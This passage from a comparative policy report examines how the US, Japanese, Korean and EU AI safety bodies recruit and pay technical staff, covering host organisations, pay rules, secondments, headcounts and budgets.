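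The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have given the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay critical technical experts more than the usual limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would also have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, according to Transformer. The draft stalled because most Democrats opposed a provision that would have overridden many state AI laws.

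In July the same two members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules for AI developers and license the organisations that audit them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no special hiring power. The new office would need people who understand frontier models, and would probably recruit from the same pool as the centre. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

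### A laboratory run by a contractor

FAS proposes a bigger change, in which Commerce would sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre. Under this arrangement, an agency pays for a laboratory and sets its goals, but a university, company or non-profit runs it under contract. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way, and the non-profit MITRE runs a cybersecurity centre for NIST.

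The contractor would employ the laboratory's staff, so federal pay scales, job classifications and hiring procedures would not apply to them. The government caps how much of a contractor employee's pay it will reimburse, but the cap is far above the federal salary ceiling. The contractor could hire researchers as quickly as its own procedures allowed.

The contractor model removes the legal ceiling on pay, but Congress must still fund the salaries, and existing laboratories do not necessarily pay as much as AI companies. FAS compares its full-scale proposal with the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person, including buildings and computers, so the average salary must be lower than the top federal rate, though a few people may earn much more. If the new laboratory doubled federal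 salaries, at the $700,000 per person used earlier, the same budget would pay for about 186 people instead of 700.

FAS also expects researchers to accept less than industry pay in return for the freedom to study important problems and publish the results. It points out that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs at much lower salaries. The argument is sensible, but the laboratory would have the same sponsor as the centre, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The laboratory's contract would therefore need to protect the right to publish.

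Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. NIST's cybersecurity centre took 17 months from public notice to contract, with recruitment still to follow. Commerce would first have to show that no existing organisation could meet its needs. FAS suggests starting with a prototype of a few dozen researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is more than the AI centre's 2026 budget, and the same money could expand the AI centre sooner if suitable people would accept federal pay.

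Commerce would also need enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. FAS would give this job to an expanded centre at NIST, so the government would still have to recruit good technical staff on federal salaries. These staff would supervise people who earned much more for similar work, and some would surely apply to join the laboratory. The proposal could therefore worsen the centre's own staff shortage, which is the best reason to hesitate over it.

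Contractors also bring familiar management problems. An expert panel cited by FAS thought laboratories worked best when the sponsor set the objectives and left the methods to the researchers. The Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and people then complained of micromanagement. Critics have accused agencies of renewing contracts without properly considering alternatives, and laboratories of drifting beyond their original purpose.

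Researchers employed by a university would not work directly for the commerce secretary, which would give them more protection than they have now if the secretary disliked their findings. That protection would be limited, because the secretary's department would control the laboratory's funding and decide whether to renew the contract.

### A foundation for donations

The EPIC Act, introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a non-profit NIST Foundation. IFP recommends the foundation as a way for companies and philanthropies to pay for large fellowship programmes and joint projects with the centre. A foundation could pay fellows more than a federal salary and would not need to wait for the annual spending law. FAS likens it to the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

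IFP and FAS both treat it as a supplement. The centre would still need appropriations for its core work, and its permanent staff would stay on federal pay. Donors can also change their minds, so they are a poor source of money for a team that has to test every new model.

The source of donated money is a bigger concern than its reliability. AI companies can give the most, and they would also benefit most from lenient testers. Even if a fellow paid from their donations did honest work, a favourable report on a donor's model would look suspect. Congress could bar AI developers from funding anything connected with evaluations, though this would exclude some of the most likely donors.

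The administration has more routine options that avoid this problem. IFP notes that other agencies can buy evaluation work from the centre, and that Commerce has a fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses.

### Experts on call

The Institute for Law & AI is concerned with emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. It estimates that even the faster ways of hiring federal employees routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year.

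Its main proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up when needed, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. NIST is one possible host, along with the White House and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The government could also pay contractors a retainer to keep specialists available.

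Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve would work similarly but handle more routine tasks. Its members could serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their private-sector jobs. Mahmood suggests a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon.

A reserve would bring in people who would never give up an AI company's salary, at a fraction of the cost of employing them all year. Permanent staff would still be needed to build the tests, run them on each new model and notice that a crisis has begun. At 130 days each, it would take two reservists to fill one full-time post.

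The plan would be weakest in the kind of emergency it is designed for. If a company's model caused the crisis, the people who understood the model best would work for that company. They would have a financial interest in the outcome, and their employer would want to keep them on its own work. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that organisations may refuse to lend experts when they are most valuable. The government could recruit more reservists from universities and non-profits, but few would know how the failed model worked internally.

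## Japan: an institute staffed through the Information-technology Promotion Agency

Borrowed and part-time people make up much of the everyday workforce at the Japan AI Safety Institute, whereas American reformers propose borrowed experts mainly as a supplement to permanent staff. The institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), describes it as a "virtual organization".

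The institute's host, IPA, answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council run by the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy, sets the institute's direction, and a steering committee under the institute's director decides on projects, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The 12 ministries and five related organisations thus have a say in the institute's work, but IPA employs its staff. According to the annual report, the ministries and organisations have different rules for handling information, and the many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly.

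### How IPA sets pay

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of public body that carries out government work at arm's length from the ministries. Its minister sets its objectives for several years at a time and approves its plan for meeting them, but IPA hires its own staff. They are not civil servants, so the civil service pay tables do not apply to them directly.

The Act on General Rules for Incorporated Administrative Agencies lets IPA set its own pay standards, which it must publish and report to the minister. IPA has to consider the pay of national civil servants, pay in private companies, its own performance and the kind of work its staff do. The law sets no fixed ceiling like the American $197,200, and IPA can use the reference to private pay as a good argument for paying AI specialists more than officials of the same age.

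In practice, IPA has less freedom than this suggests. The plan that the minister approves includes an estimate of total staff costs, so a few very high salaries would leave less for everyone else. Agencies also publish a yearly index comparing their pay with the civil service's, and must explain a high score. An agency full of IT specialists can justify a somewhat higher average, but would struggle to justify paying several times the official rate.

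In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to let the institute hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, with annual salaries higher and more flexible than civil servants'. The request appears in 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft Cabinet Office plan for strengthening the institute. The committee's request suggests that IPA did not already feel free to hire on these terms.

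Another Japanese host might have had a stronger legal case for high pay. A 2016 law requires a few leading national research bodies, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), to consider the need for internationally outstanding talent when they set pay. RIKEN and AIST are both partners of the institute, but IPA is not one of the bodies the law covers. The law would make high salaries easier to justify at either partner, though it does not guarantee them.

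The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide for recruits and companies that second staff to it, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), gives no salary figures. Applicants have to ask about pay, whereas British and American job adverts state the range. The institute requires a score of at least 730 on the TOEIC English test, basic knowledge of AI safety and the ability to write guidelines and teaching materials. For its technical team, it also looks for practical experience of AI development.

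### Who works there and who pays them

Recruits become IPA employees, but the institute has several other ways to bring people in:

| Route | Who pays | Time at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Employee hired for the institute | IPA | Usually full time |
| IPA employee with a second role at the institute | IPA | Part of the week |
| Official lent by a ministry | Probably IPA | Postings of one to two years |
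| Company employee on secondment | The company, which IPA reimburses at IPA's own rate | Full time, or two to three days a week |
| Researcher shared with a partner body (proposed) | The two employers, by agreement | Shared |
| Expert adviser | IPA, by the hour | Occasional |
| Working-group member | Nobody | Occasional |

The reimbursement rule lets a company employee keep a salary that IPA could not offer. Suppose a company pays an engineer ¥15 million a year and IPA's rate for the job is ¥9 million. If she keeps her usual pay and IPA reimburses ¥9 million, the company covers the other ¥6 million. The Japanese institute therefore gets around its host's pay scale with a private-sector subsidy, while the British institute funds its technical allowance with public money.

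Side jobs and second posts are normal, even among the institute's leaders. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. Deputy director Kenji Hiramoto also runs IPA's digital infrastructure centre. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a set of slides on responding to AI incidents, lists a second post in that centre for the institute's technology lead, Kazuaki Nimura. Staff normally work in the office, but the institute allows remote work where the job or personal circumstances call for it.

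The headcount overstates the institute's capacity because not all staff work there full time. The guide lists 35 staff in December 2025, of whom 20 worked full time. If the other 15 averaged half a week each, the institute had the equivalent of 27.5 full-time staff.

The arrangement brings in people who would not take a permanent job at IPA. The institute drew widely on outsiders when it tested AI models in several languages with its foreign counterparts. *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025), which describes the exercise, was written by people from organisations including IPA, a start-up called SherLOCK, the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics and Sompo's insurance company. One of them, Satoshi Sekine of the National Institute of Informatics, had become a deputy director of the safety institute by July 2026.

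Short postings make it harder to keep knowledge in the institute. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials for one to two years each. Once that rotation is established, the institute will lose between six and 13 of them every year and have to train their successors.

The Japan AI Safety Institute set out a staffing plan in a January 2026 presentation, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果*. It proposes to offer private-sector recruits stable jobs instead of fixed-term ones. It also wants to recruit Japanese people living abroad and to share researchers with four partner bodies through cross-appointments, in which a person holds a post at two organisations. Under the plan, time at the institute must also help a researcher's career. This is sensible because an academic who spends two years writing guidelines may have few publications to show for it.

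### What companies get for lending staff

The institute openly tells companies what they gain from seconding staff. Seconded employees learn from highly skilled colleagues and can pass on the latest information within confidentiality limits. They return to their company one day a month to report and to collect its requests. The company can suggest what the institute should build, though the institute decides. The company also gets priority when it requests speakers from the institute for its seminars.

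A lending company can also bid for the institute's contracts, except on projects in which its secondee is directly involved. This restriction is narrow, because a secondee on a neighbouring team may know which tools the institute plans to buy and roughly what it expects to pay. That would help her employer even if she did not work on the project.

The conflict is still manageable because the institute has so far mostly written guides and built tools for companies to test their own systems. A company that helps write voluntary guidance has limited power to harm a competitor. Sompo, an insurer, does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, so Murakami's second job is less awkward than one at an AI developer would be.

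The risk will grow if these plans go ahead. The ruling party wants AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test frontier models before release, and the Cabinet Office plans to evaluate whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A tester on loan from a Japanese AI company would see a competitor's unreleased product while reporting to her employer once a month. Confidentiality rules would forbid her to discuss it, but the competitor might still reasonably refuse to hand over the model. The institute would do better to use its own employees, or researchers from public bodies, for this work.

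### Sixty, one hundred or two hundred

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that a draft of the national AI plan called for the institute's staff of roughly 30 to double "immediately". The cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025.

On 19 December the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told two ministers to aim for a 200-person institute, on the scale of Britain's, by bringing in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities. The Cabinet Office quotes this instruction in its plan, but its roadmap gives only 60 people in fiscal 2026, which runs to March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200.

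In its January presentation, the institute also treats about 100 people as matching Britain's staffing, perhaps because it counts only the British technical staff. The distinction between technical and total staff matters because an institute could reach 200 by adding administrators and still have far fewer people who can test a model.

The institute had barely begun to grow by spring. It had 20 dedicated staff in January, or just over 30 counting IPA employees who also held roles there. The annual report gives about 30 in March, and the Cabinet Office counted 31 in April, including people with posts at IPA or RIKEN. The small differences probably reflect whom each count includes. The institute's July overview gives no headcount.

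Ministries are supposed to provide much of the increase. The January presentation called for about 25 officials so that the institute could reach 60 staff quickly, and the Cabinet Office provisionally listed 13. The Cabinet Office began asking ministries for them in mid-February and expected them to arrive between April and July. The expansion was described as "immediate" but was expected to take up to seven months, even though the government was only moving its own employees.

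Most of the 13 officials would not be technical staff. Three would handle planning, contracts and personnel, one would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and robotics. Only three would work on AI security and national security. The Cabinet Office asked for officials able to do this work, typically assistant directors or section chiefs, rather than AI researchers. The new staff would free the existing specialists from paperwork but do little to ease the shortage of technical talent.

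Japan's institute was not far behind the US centre in headcount. The Cabinet Office estimated in 2024 that the US centre had about 30 staff, though the number is about 60 according to the Japanese institute's annual report. However, the US centre could evaluate frontier models, while the Cabinet Office judged that the Japanese institute could neither build its own evaluation tools nor carry out evaluations itself. As an example, it cited a tool for detecting harmful AI output that the institute had paid NEC and others to develop and then published under its own name. The institute also did not check models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.

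### From ¥380 million to ¥8.8 billion

The institute's funding grew much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget alongside the institute's headcount. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, most of which the institute and its partners would spend in 2026. At the exchange rates the Cabinet Office uses, that is about $59 million or £44 million, almost six times what Congress appropriated for the US centre in 2026.

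Little of the ¥8.8 billion seems meant for salaries. 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for part of the money, shows that part passing from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to IPA as a grant and finally to private companies under contract. The ministry's targets include a guide, a tool, three datasets and an evaluation program, but none concerns the number of staff. Another part of the money pays AIST to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

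The regular budget is smaller and less clear. For fiscal 2026 the Cabinet Office requested ¥680 million for a new item that includes help from the institute and its partners in making AI agents secure, according to 内閣府's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. A later Cabinet Office paper with the same title puts the whole government's AI budget for the year at ¥502.7 billion, up from ¥196.9 billion. The economy ministry's project to develop foundation models for robots accounts for ¥387.3 billion of the new total.

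More funding may follow in fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office requested ¥100.9 billion to spread the use of specialised AI, according to 内閣府's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026). The Cabinet Office included safety evaluations of advanced models in this item, but did not specify how much they would receive or whether the institute would carry them out.

### Money, pay or too few specialists

Officials disagree about why the institute stayed small. The economy ministry calls its staff and budget weak, and the Cabinet Office blames a shortage of people and money for the institute's lack of technical ability. The institute puts more weight on recruitment. Its annual report says AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make them even harder to recruit.

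Budget is a good explanation for the period before 2026. If a technical employee costs ¥20 million a year including overheads, ¥380 million would pay for 19 people and leave nothing for computing. IPA's ordinary grant probably covered some salaries as well, but so small a budget could not have funded a large testing team at any pay scale. The economy ministry's view is also worth taking seriously because the ministry oversees IPA and is admitting to a weakness in its own area.

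That explanation fits 2026 less well. On the same assumption, doubling the staff by adding 30 people would cost ¥600 million a year, or about 7% of the ¥8.8 billion, so the government could afford it.

The difficulty may be that a supplementary budget is a one-off payment. A careful manager will not use it to offer someone a permanent job, but can sign a one-year contract with a company without worrying about the next budget. The ruling party's committee therefore asked for a stable operating grant from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute, which requires a change in the law. In April the Cabinet Office still listed both ideas as matters to consider.

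The shortage of specialists cannot fully explain the AI Safety Institute's difficulty in hiring. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that Japan's national research institutes already have expertise in AI safety, citing a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer that the National Institute of Informatics built and the AI Safety Institute supplied to other countries. Some of the people the AI Safety Institute needs are therefore working for its own partners. They have research careers there, and until recently the AI Safety Institute could offer them little beyond a temporary or part-time role.

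Language requirements further limit who the institute can hire. It needs people who can read English comfortably and write guidance for Japanese companies, and its overseas recruitment plan mentions only Japanese people living abroad. Higher pay might bring some of them home, but it would not open the jobs to the many AI researchers who speak no Japanese.

The evidence that pay itself deters applicants is weak. It is mainly the institute's own complaint and the ruling party's request, and neither gives examples of people who turned down an offer. The claim is plausible, especially since company secondments let the institute use people on private salaries. Headcount stayed flat for four months after a budget increase, but that is too short a period to show that the pay scale was the cause, because new money has to pass through two government departments and IPA before anyone can advertise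 a job.

The 60-person target for March 2027 is a better test, provided the institute publishes its mix of staff as well as the total. If it reaches 60 mostly with officials on loan while technical posts stay empty, IPA's pay and short contracts are more likely to be the obstacle than a lack of money.

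## South Korea: an institute inside a government-funded research institute

The Korean institute's host, ETRI, is a research organisation that develops AI, unlike Japan's IPA. ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute among its departments, alongside laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and other technologies. The safety institute therefore has colleagues with some of the skills it needs, but it must compete with ETRI's laboratories for people with those skills.

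People who join the institute become ETRI employees rather than civil servants, so civil service grades and pay tables do not apply to them directly. ETRI still recruits much like a public body. Its notice for summer trainees, *2026년 하계 연구연수생 공개채용* (2026), announces an open competition for up to 169 places in 110 fields. Applicants may choose only one field, and anyone barred from government employment under the civil service law cannot apply. ETRI screens applications blind, which normally means hiding details such as the candidate's university.

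The trainees are undergraduates, so the notice is weak evidence of how ETRI hires experienced engineers. In late 2022, the government told research institutes to stop using blind hiring for researchers.

### Posts, wage bills and outside projects

The government has traditionally limited both the number of posts at a research institute and its total wage bill. The limit on posts is *H* in the earlier formula. A limit on the wage bill is more flexible, but as at IPA, a big raise for one AI specialist leaves less for everyone else.

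Until January 2024, ETRI was also a designated public institution, which made it subject to the finance ministry's general rules on staffing and pay. The government then removed that designation from ETRI and other science institutes, leaving the science ministry to supervise them. The institutes gained more freedom in hiring but still relied on the government for much of the money for wages.

Under what Koreans call the project-based system, ETRI's researchers also had to compete for outside projects that funded their work and part of their wages. The government has now moved to abolish this system and fund wages more steadily, according to *전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중* (김, 2026), an article about ETRI's new research programmes. The old system was a poor fit for safety testing, because few companies would pay for a test that might embarrass them. Steadier funding should help, though it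 does not in itself raise salaries.

### Royalties for salaries

The government announced its royalties reform on 26 June 2024. Companies pay royalties to use an institute's patents and other inventions, and ETRI could now put that income towards a specialist's salary instead of relying on its ordinary wage budget.

The Asia Business Daily called ETRI the biggest beneficiary of the reform. Its ₩101.2 billion in royalties over three years averages about ₩34 billion a year. The day after the announcement, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, linked the reform to his search for the AI institute's first director, saying it had opened a path to hiring the best people. He named as a candidate Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the cloud business of the internet company Naver.

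To attract someone like Ha, ETRI would have had to offer an executive's salary. Naver's chief executive earned ₩600 million in 2023, excluding bonuses, twice the salary of the director of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid heads of a government-funded research institute. With royalties, ETRI could offer the new director more than it paid Bang.

A salary of ₩600 million would take less than 2% of ETRI's annual royalties, and an extra ₩50 million for each of 30 staff would cost ₩1.5 billion, or a little over 4%. ETRI could not spend all its royalties on recruitment, because some go to the inventors, but it could probably have found these amounts.

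ETRI eventually appointed Kim Myung-joo, a university professor. There is no public evidence that royalties raised his pay or anyone else's at the AI Safety Institute. Raising pay that way would have required Bang to give a new department income that other laboratories had earned, and those laboratories could reasonably have objected. ETRI could show whether royalties were used this way by publishing how much royalty income each department spends on salaries.

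Chief executives' pay is also weak evidence of what engineers earn, and engineers make up most of the staff a testing institute needs. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists no salary on its careers page, so an engineer at Naver cannot tell from the page how large a pay cut she would take.

When South Korea's institute opened, the Asia Business Daily compared it with the British institute, where salaries reportedly reached ₩200 million and made recruitment easier. That is about £109,000 at the exchange rate implied by recent Korean budget comparisons. At the same rate, the usual British offer to a research engineer, £85,000 to £95,000, is roughly ₩157 million to ₩175 million. These figures are useful benchmarks for a Korean pay offer, although Korean engineers would also compare it with salaries at Naver or Samsung.

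### Staffing since the opening

The government's original plan was for ten ETRI employees and some secondees from other organisations to open the institute, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. About 20 recruits would join them later. The institute opened slightly below that plan:

| Date | Staff | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
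| October 2024 (plan) | 10 | ETRI employees at the opening, excluding other secondees |
| November 2024 | 8 | ETRI employees at the opening |
| January 2025 (plan) | 18 | Whole institute |
| Later (plan) | About 30 | Whole institute |
| September 2026 | 7 | Evaluation office only |

The 2026 figure comes from documents that the science ministry and the institute gave to the legislator Lee Jeong-heon. 김 reports that one of the seven people handles law and standards, which leaves six to test models.

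The published figures omit the institute's current headcount and number of vacancies, so they don't show whether it reached 18 or 30 staff. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists separate sections for policy and international work, for evaluation and for research. Some people in the research section probably count as technical staff too, so comparing Korea's six evaluators with Britain's more than 100 technical staff exaggerates the gap.

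If the institute did reach 30 people, its six evaluators are a fifth of its staff, and it might be able to do more testing by moving people from other sections into evaluation, without hiring anyone. Lee's figures would be much more useful if they included the other sections.

### What ₩8.9 billion pays for

The institute's 2026 budget is ₩8.9 billion, compared with about ₩121.6 billion in Britain and ₩23.2 billion in the United States, according to Lee's office. Korea has about 7% of the British budget and, counting only its evaluators, about 6% as many technical staff. One would expect the two percentages to be similar if money were the main constraint.

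The American comparison fits less well. The US centre has 2.6 times the Korean budget but nearly six times as many evaluators. At the American ratio of evaluators to budget, the Korean institute would have 13. The comparison is rough because the American count may include people who do not run tests. Still, the gap could mean that the Korean institute struggles to recruit evaluators or spends more of its budget on other work.

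The budget would limit hiring in any case. If an employee costs ₩200 million a year including overheads, 30 people would cost ₩6 billion, two-thirds of the total. Another seven evaluators would add ₩1.4 billion, and to pay for them the institute might have to cut its computing, which is already short. It uses five servers with the specialised chips that run AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office says this is too little to test the largest models properly.

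The institute may get more money in 2027. The science ministry plans to spend ₩27.4 billion on AI safety and trust that year, 36% more than in 2026, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). That sum also covers work on deepfakes and ethics, and the article does not give the institute's share. If the institute's budget also rose by 36%, it would reach about ₩12 billion.

The ministry plans to spend 224 times as much, ₩6.149 trillion, on developing AI models and on computing and data. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to one. One project to buy AI servers would cost ₩3.85 trillion, more than 400 times the institute's 2026 budget. ETRI's pay scale does not explain why the government chose to fund a small institute when it could afford a larger one, though a more powerful host might have argued harder for money.

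### A small staff with many jobs

The Asia Business Daily criticised the ETRI affiliation in November 2024, partly over international work. The institute had just joined a ten-member international network, and Korea had promised cooperation agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan. Eight people could hardly handle this work and also build a testing programme.

At the opening, Kim Myung-joo pointed to a new consortium of 24 companies, universities and other organisations that would work with the institute. Each company and university had presented what it could contribute. These partners can lend expertise and help with research, but they cannot represent the Korean government in talks with foreign institutes.

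In an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim said it had evaluated models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products (김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). It had also taken part in testing AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body. In June 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI, as 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. The institute worked internationally despite its small staff, though the staff's size probably limited how much it could do.

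Kim accepts that his institute cannot carry out every safety evaluation. He wants specialist companies to share the work, because testing whether a model helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different skills from testing whether it fosters addiction in teenagers. This is sensible for a small institute. But a company that depends on AI developers for business has a reason to be lenient with them, so the institute would still need experts who could check the company's results.

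Those companies would also need trained people. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkforBL, told ZDNet Korea that the country has programmes to train AI, semiconductor and security specialists but no proper equivalent for AI trustworthiness. His company offers such training, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, any Korean host would find suitable recruits scarce, and moving the institute out of ETRI would not fix the shortage.

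Even a well-staffed institute cannot test a model that its developer refuses to share. Kim says companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate their models, and he wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. He has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

Meanwhile the institute is taking on more work. As early as the start of 2027, it plans to open a website where the public can report harm from AI and be directed to the right agency. Eighty volunteers have begun sending in examples of errors and risks, which the institute has to verify before using them in its research.

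### The AI Basic Act and calls for independence

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. Article 12 gives the institute a legal basis, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Under the Act, the science minister can establish, designate or operate such an institute, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. This legal basis would make it harder for a later government to close the institute quietly.

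The Act left the institute inside ETRI. Article 12 allows the government to fund the institute but does not set a minimum budget or number of posts. Eight months after the law took effect, the institute still had only six technical evaluators.

But the law probably gave them more to do. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the institute as overseeing safety and trust assessments. Companies with the largest models must identify and reduce risks and submit the results to the science minister. Someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether those results are convincing, and the institute's staff are the obvious candidates.

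Lee wants to amend the Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over personnel. He argues that its place inside ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. The second argument is stronger, because ETRI develops AI and the institute's testers could one day have to examine a system their own employer helped to build.

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills it describes cover subjects such as AI agents, training data, labels on AI-generated content and workers' rights, and none would separate the institute from ETRI. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security, which could give the evaluators even more work.

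Independence would let the institute choose its own recruits and perhaps pay them more than ETRI does. But if it remained a government-funded research institute, the government would probably still control its wage bill. The institute would also lose any chance of a share in ETRI's royalties, and would have to run its own payroll, purchasing and recruitment. Lee is therefore right to ask for a separate budget as well as control over personnel, but that budget would have to be larger than the current ₩8.9 billion, or some of the institute's first new hires would have to be administrators.

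## European Union: recruiting AI specialists under the Commission's staff rules

The EU's AI Office is also part of a larger organisation, the European Commission, but unlike the Korean institute it has to enforce a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has policed the companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

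If the AI Office has too few testers, a company may break the law unnoticed, or the Commission may fine it on weak technical evidence and lose in court. The same shortage at the British institute means it tests fewer models. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and its staff now have to judge the answers.

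### Staff categories and the pay grid

The EU Staff Regulations, and a companion set of rules for non-permanent staff, apply to every EU institution and agency. The salaries below are approximate figures for Brussels in 2025, before allowances:

| Category | Basic monthly pay | Maximum length | Nationality | Income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official (graduate grades) | About €6,000 to over €20,000 | Until retirement | EU | EU tax |
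| Temporary agent (graduate grades) | Same grid as officials | Usually six years | EU | EU tax |
| Contract agent (Function Group IV) | About €4,400 to over €9,000 | Six years | EU | EU tax |
| Seconded national expert | Home employer's salary, plus a daily allowance from the Commission | Usually four years | Usually EU | National tax on the salary |

EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. Its rates rise from 8% to 45%, and it takes a small share of a junior specialist's pay. The law lets the Commission make exceptions to the nationality rule, but the AI Office does not offer any in its job adverts.

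The AI Office recruits its technology specialists mainly as contract agents in Function Group IV, the highest of four groups. Its latest call for applicants, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offers a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years in total. That maximum is longer than the normal limits of two years for a British exception appointment and four for an American term appointment, but someone who leaves a secure job for the AI Office is guaranteed only one year.

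The six-year limit applies to the AI Office's specialists because the office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, a European Commission department. EU agencies and certain other bodies can give contract staff indefinite contracts, according to the Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026). A separate EU agency for AI could have offered them to its specialists, but at the same pay, because agencies use the same grid.

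### What a technology specialist takes home

The 2026 call gives no salaries. Suppose a single engineer without children starts near the bottom of Function Group IV, on €4,500 a month. At recent rates, her payslip would look roughly like this:

| Item | € a month |
|---|---|
| Basic salary | 4,500 |
| Pension contribution (about 12%) | −540 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance (about 2.6%) | −117 |
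| EU income tax | −280 |
| **Take-home pay if she already lives in Belgium** | **3,563** |
| Expatriation allowance (16% of basic salary, untaxed) | +720 |
| **Take-home pay if she moves from another country** | **4,283** |

A Level 4 engineer at the British institute earns at least £85,000 a year, or about €8,100 a month, which is 80% more than the AI Office specialist's basic salary. But after British tax, national insurance and pension contributions, the engineer takes home about €5,500 a month, only 30% more than the specialist does with the expatriation allowance. Comparisons of gross pay therefore make the AI Office look less competitive than it is.

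Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. A specialist hired near the top of that range would take home more than the British engineer. However, the Commission sets a contract agent's starting grade largely by years of experience, so even a very talented 28-year-old starts near the bottom of the range.

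The British institute solved this problem with its technical allowance. The Commission cannot introduce a similar allowance on its own, because its pay grid is part of an EU regulation that only the European Parliament and the member states can change. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the rigid scales leave little room to lure people from the private sector. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries were good for almost any other sector but not competitive for AI experts.

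### Applications and vacancies

The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* lists the requirements as a master's degree in a relevant subject and at least a year's experience. These are modest and much clearer than the customer service experience NIST asks its AI researchers to have.

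Under the 2026 call, candidates fill in the AI Office's form and register in a database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. When a post becomes vacant, DG CONNECT searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Candidates must pass the test before starting work, but passing does not guarantee an offer. They also need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another.

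Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that this process takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety rules and, according to Transformer's own disclosure, funds Transformer's publisher.

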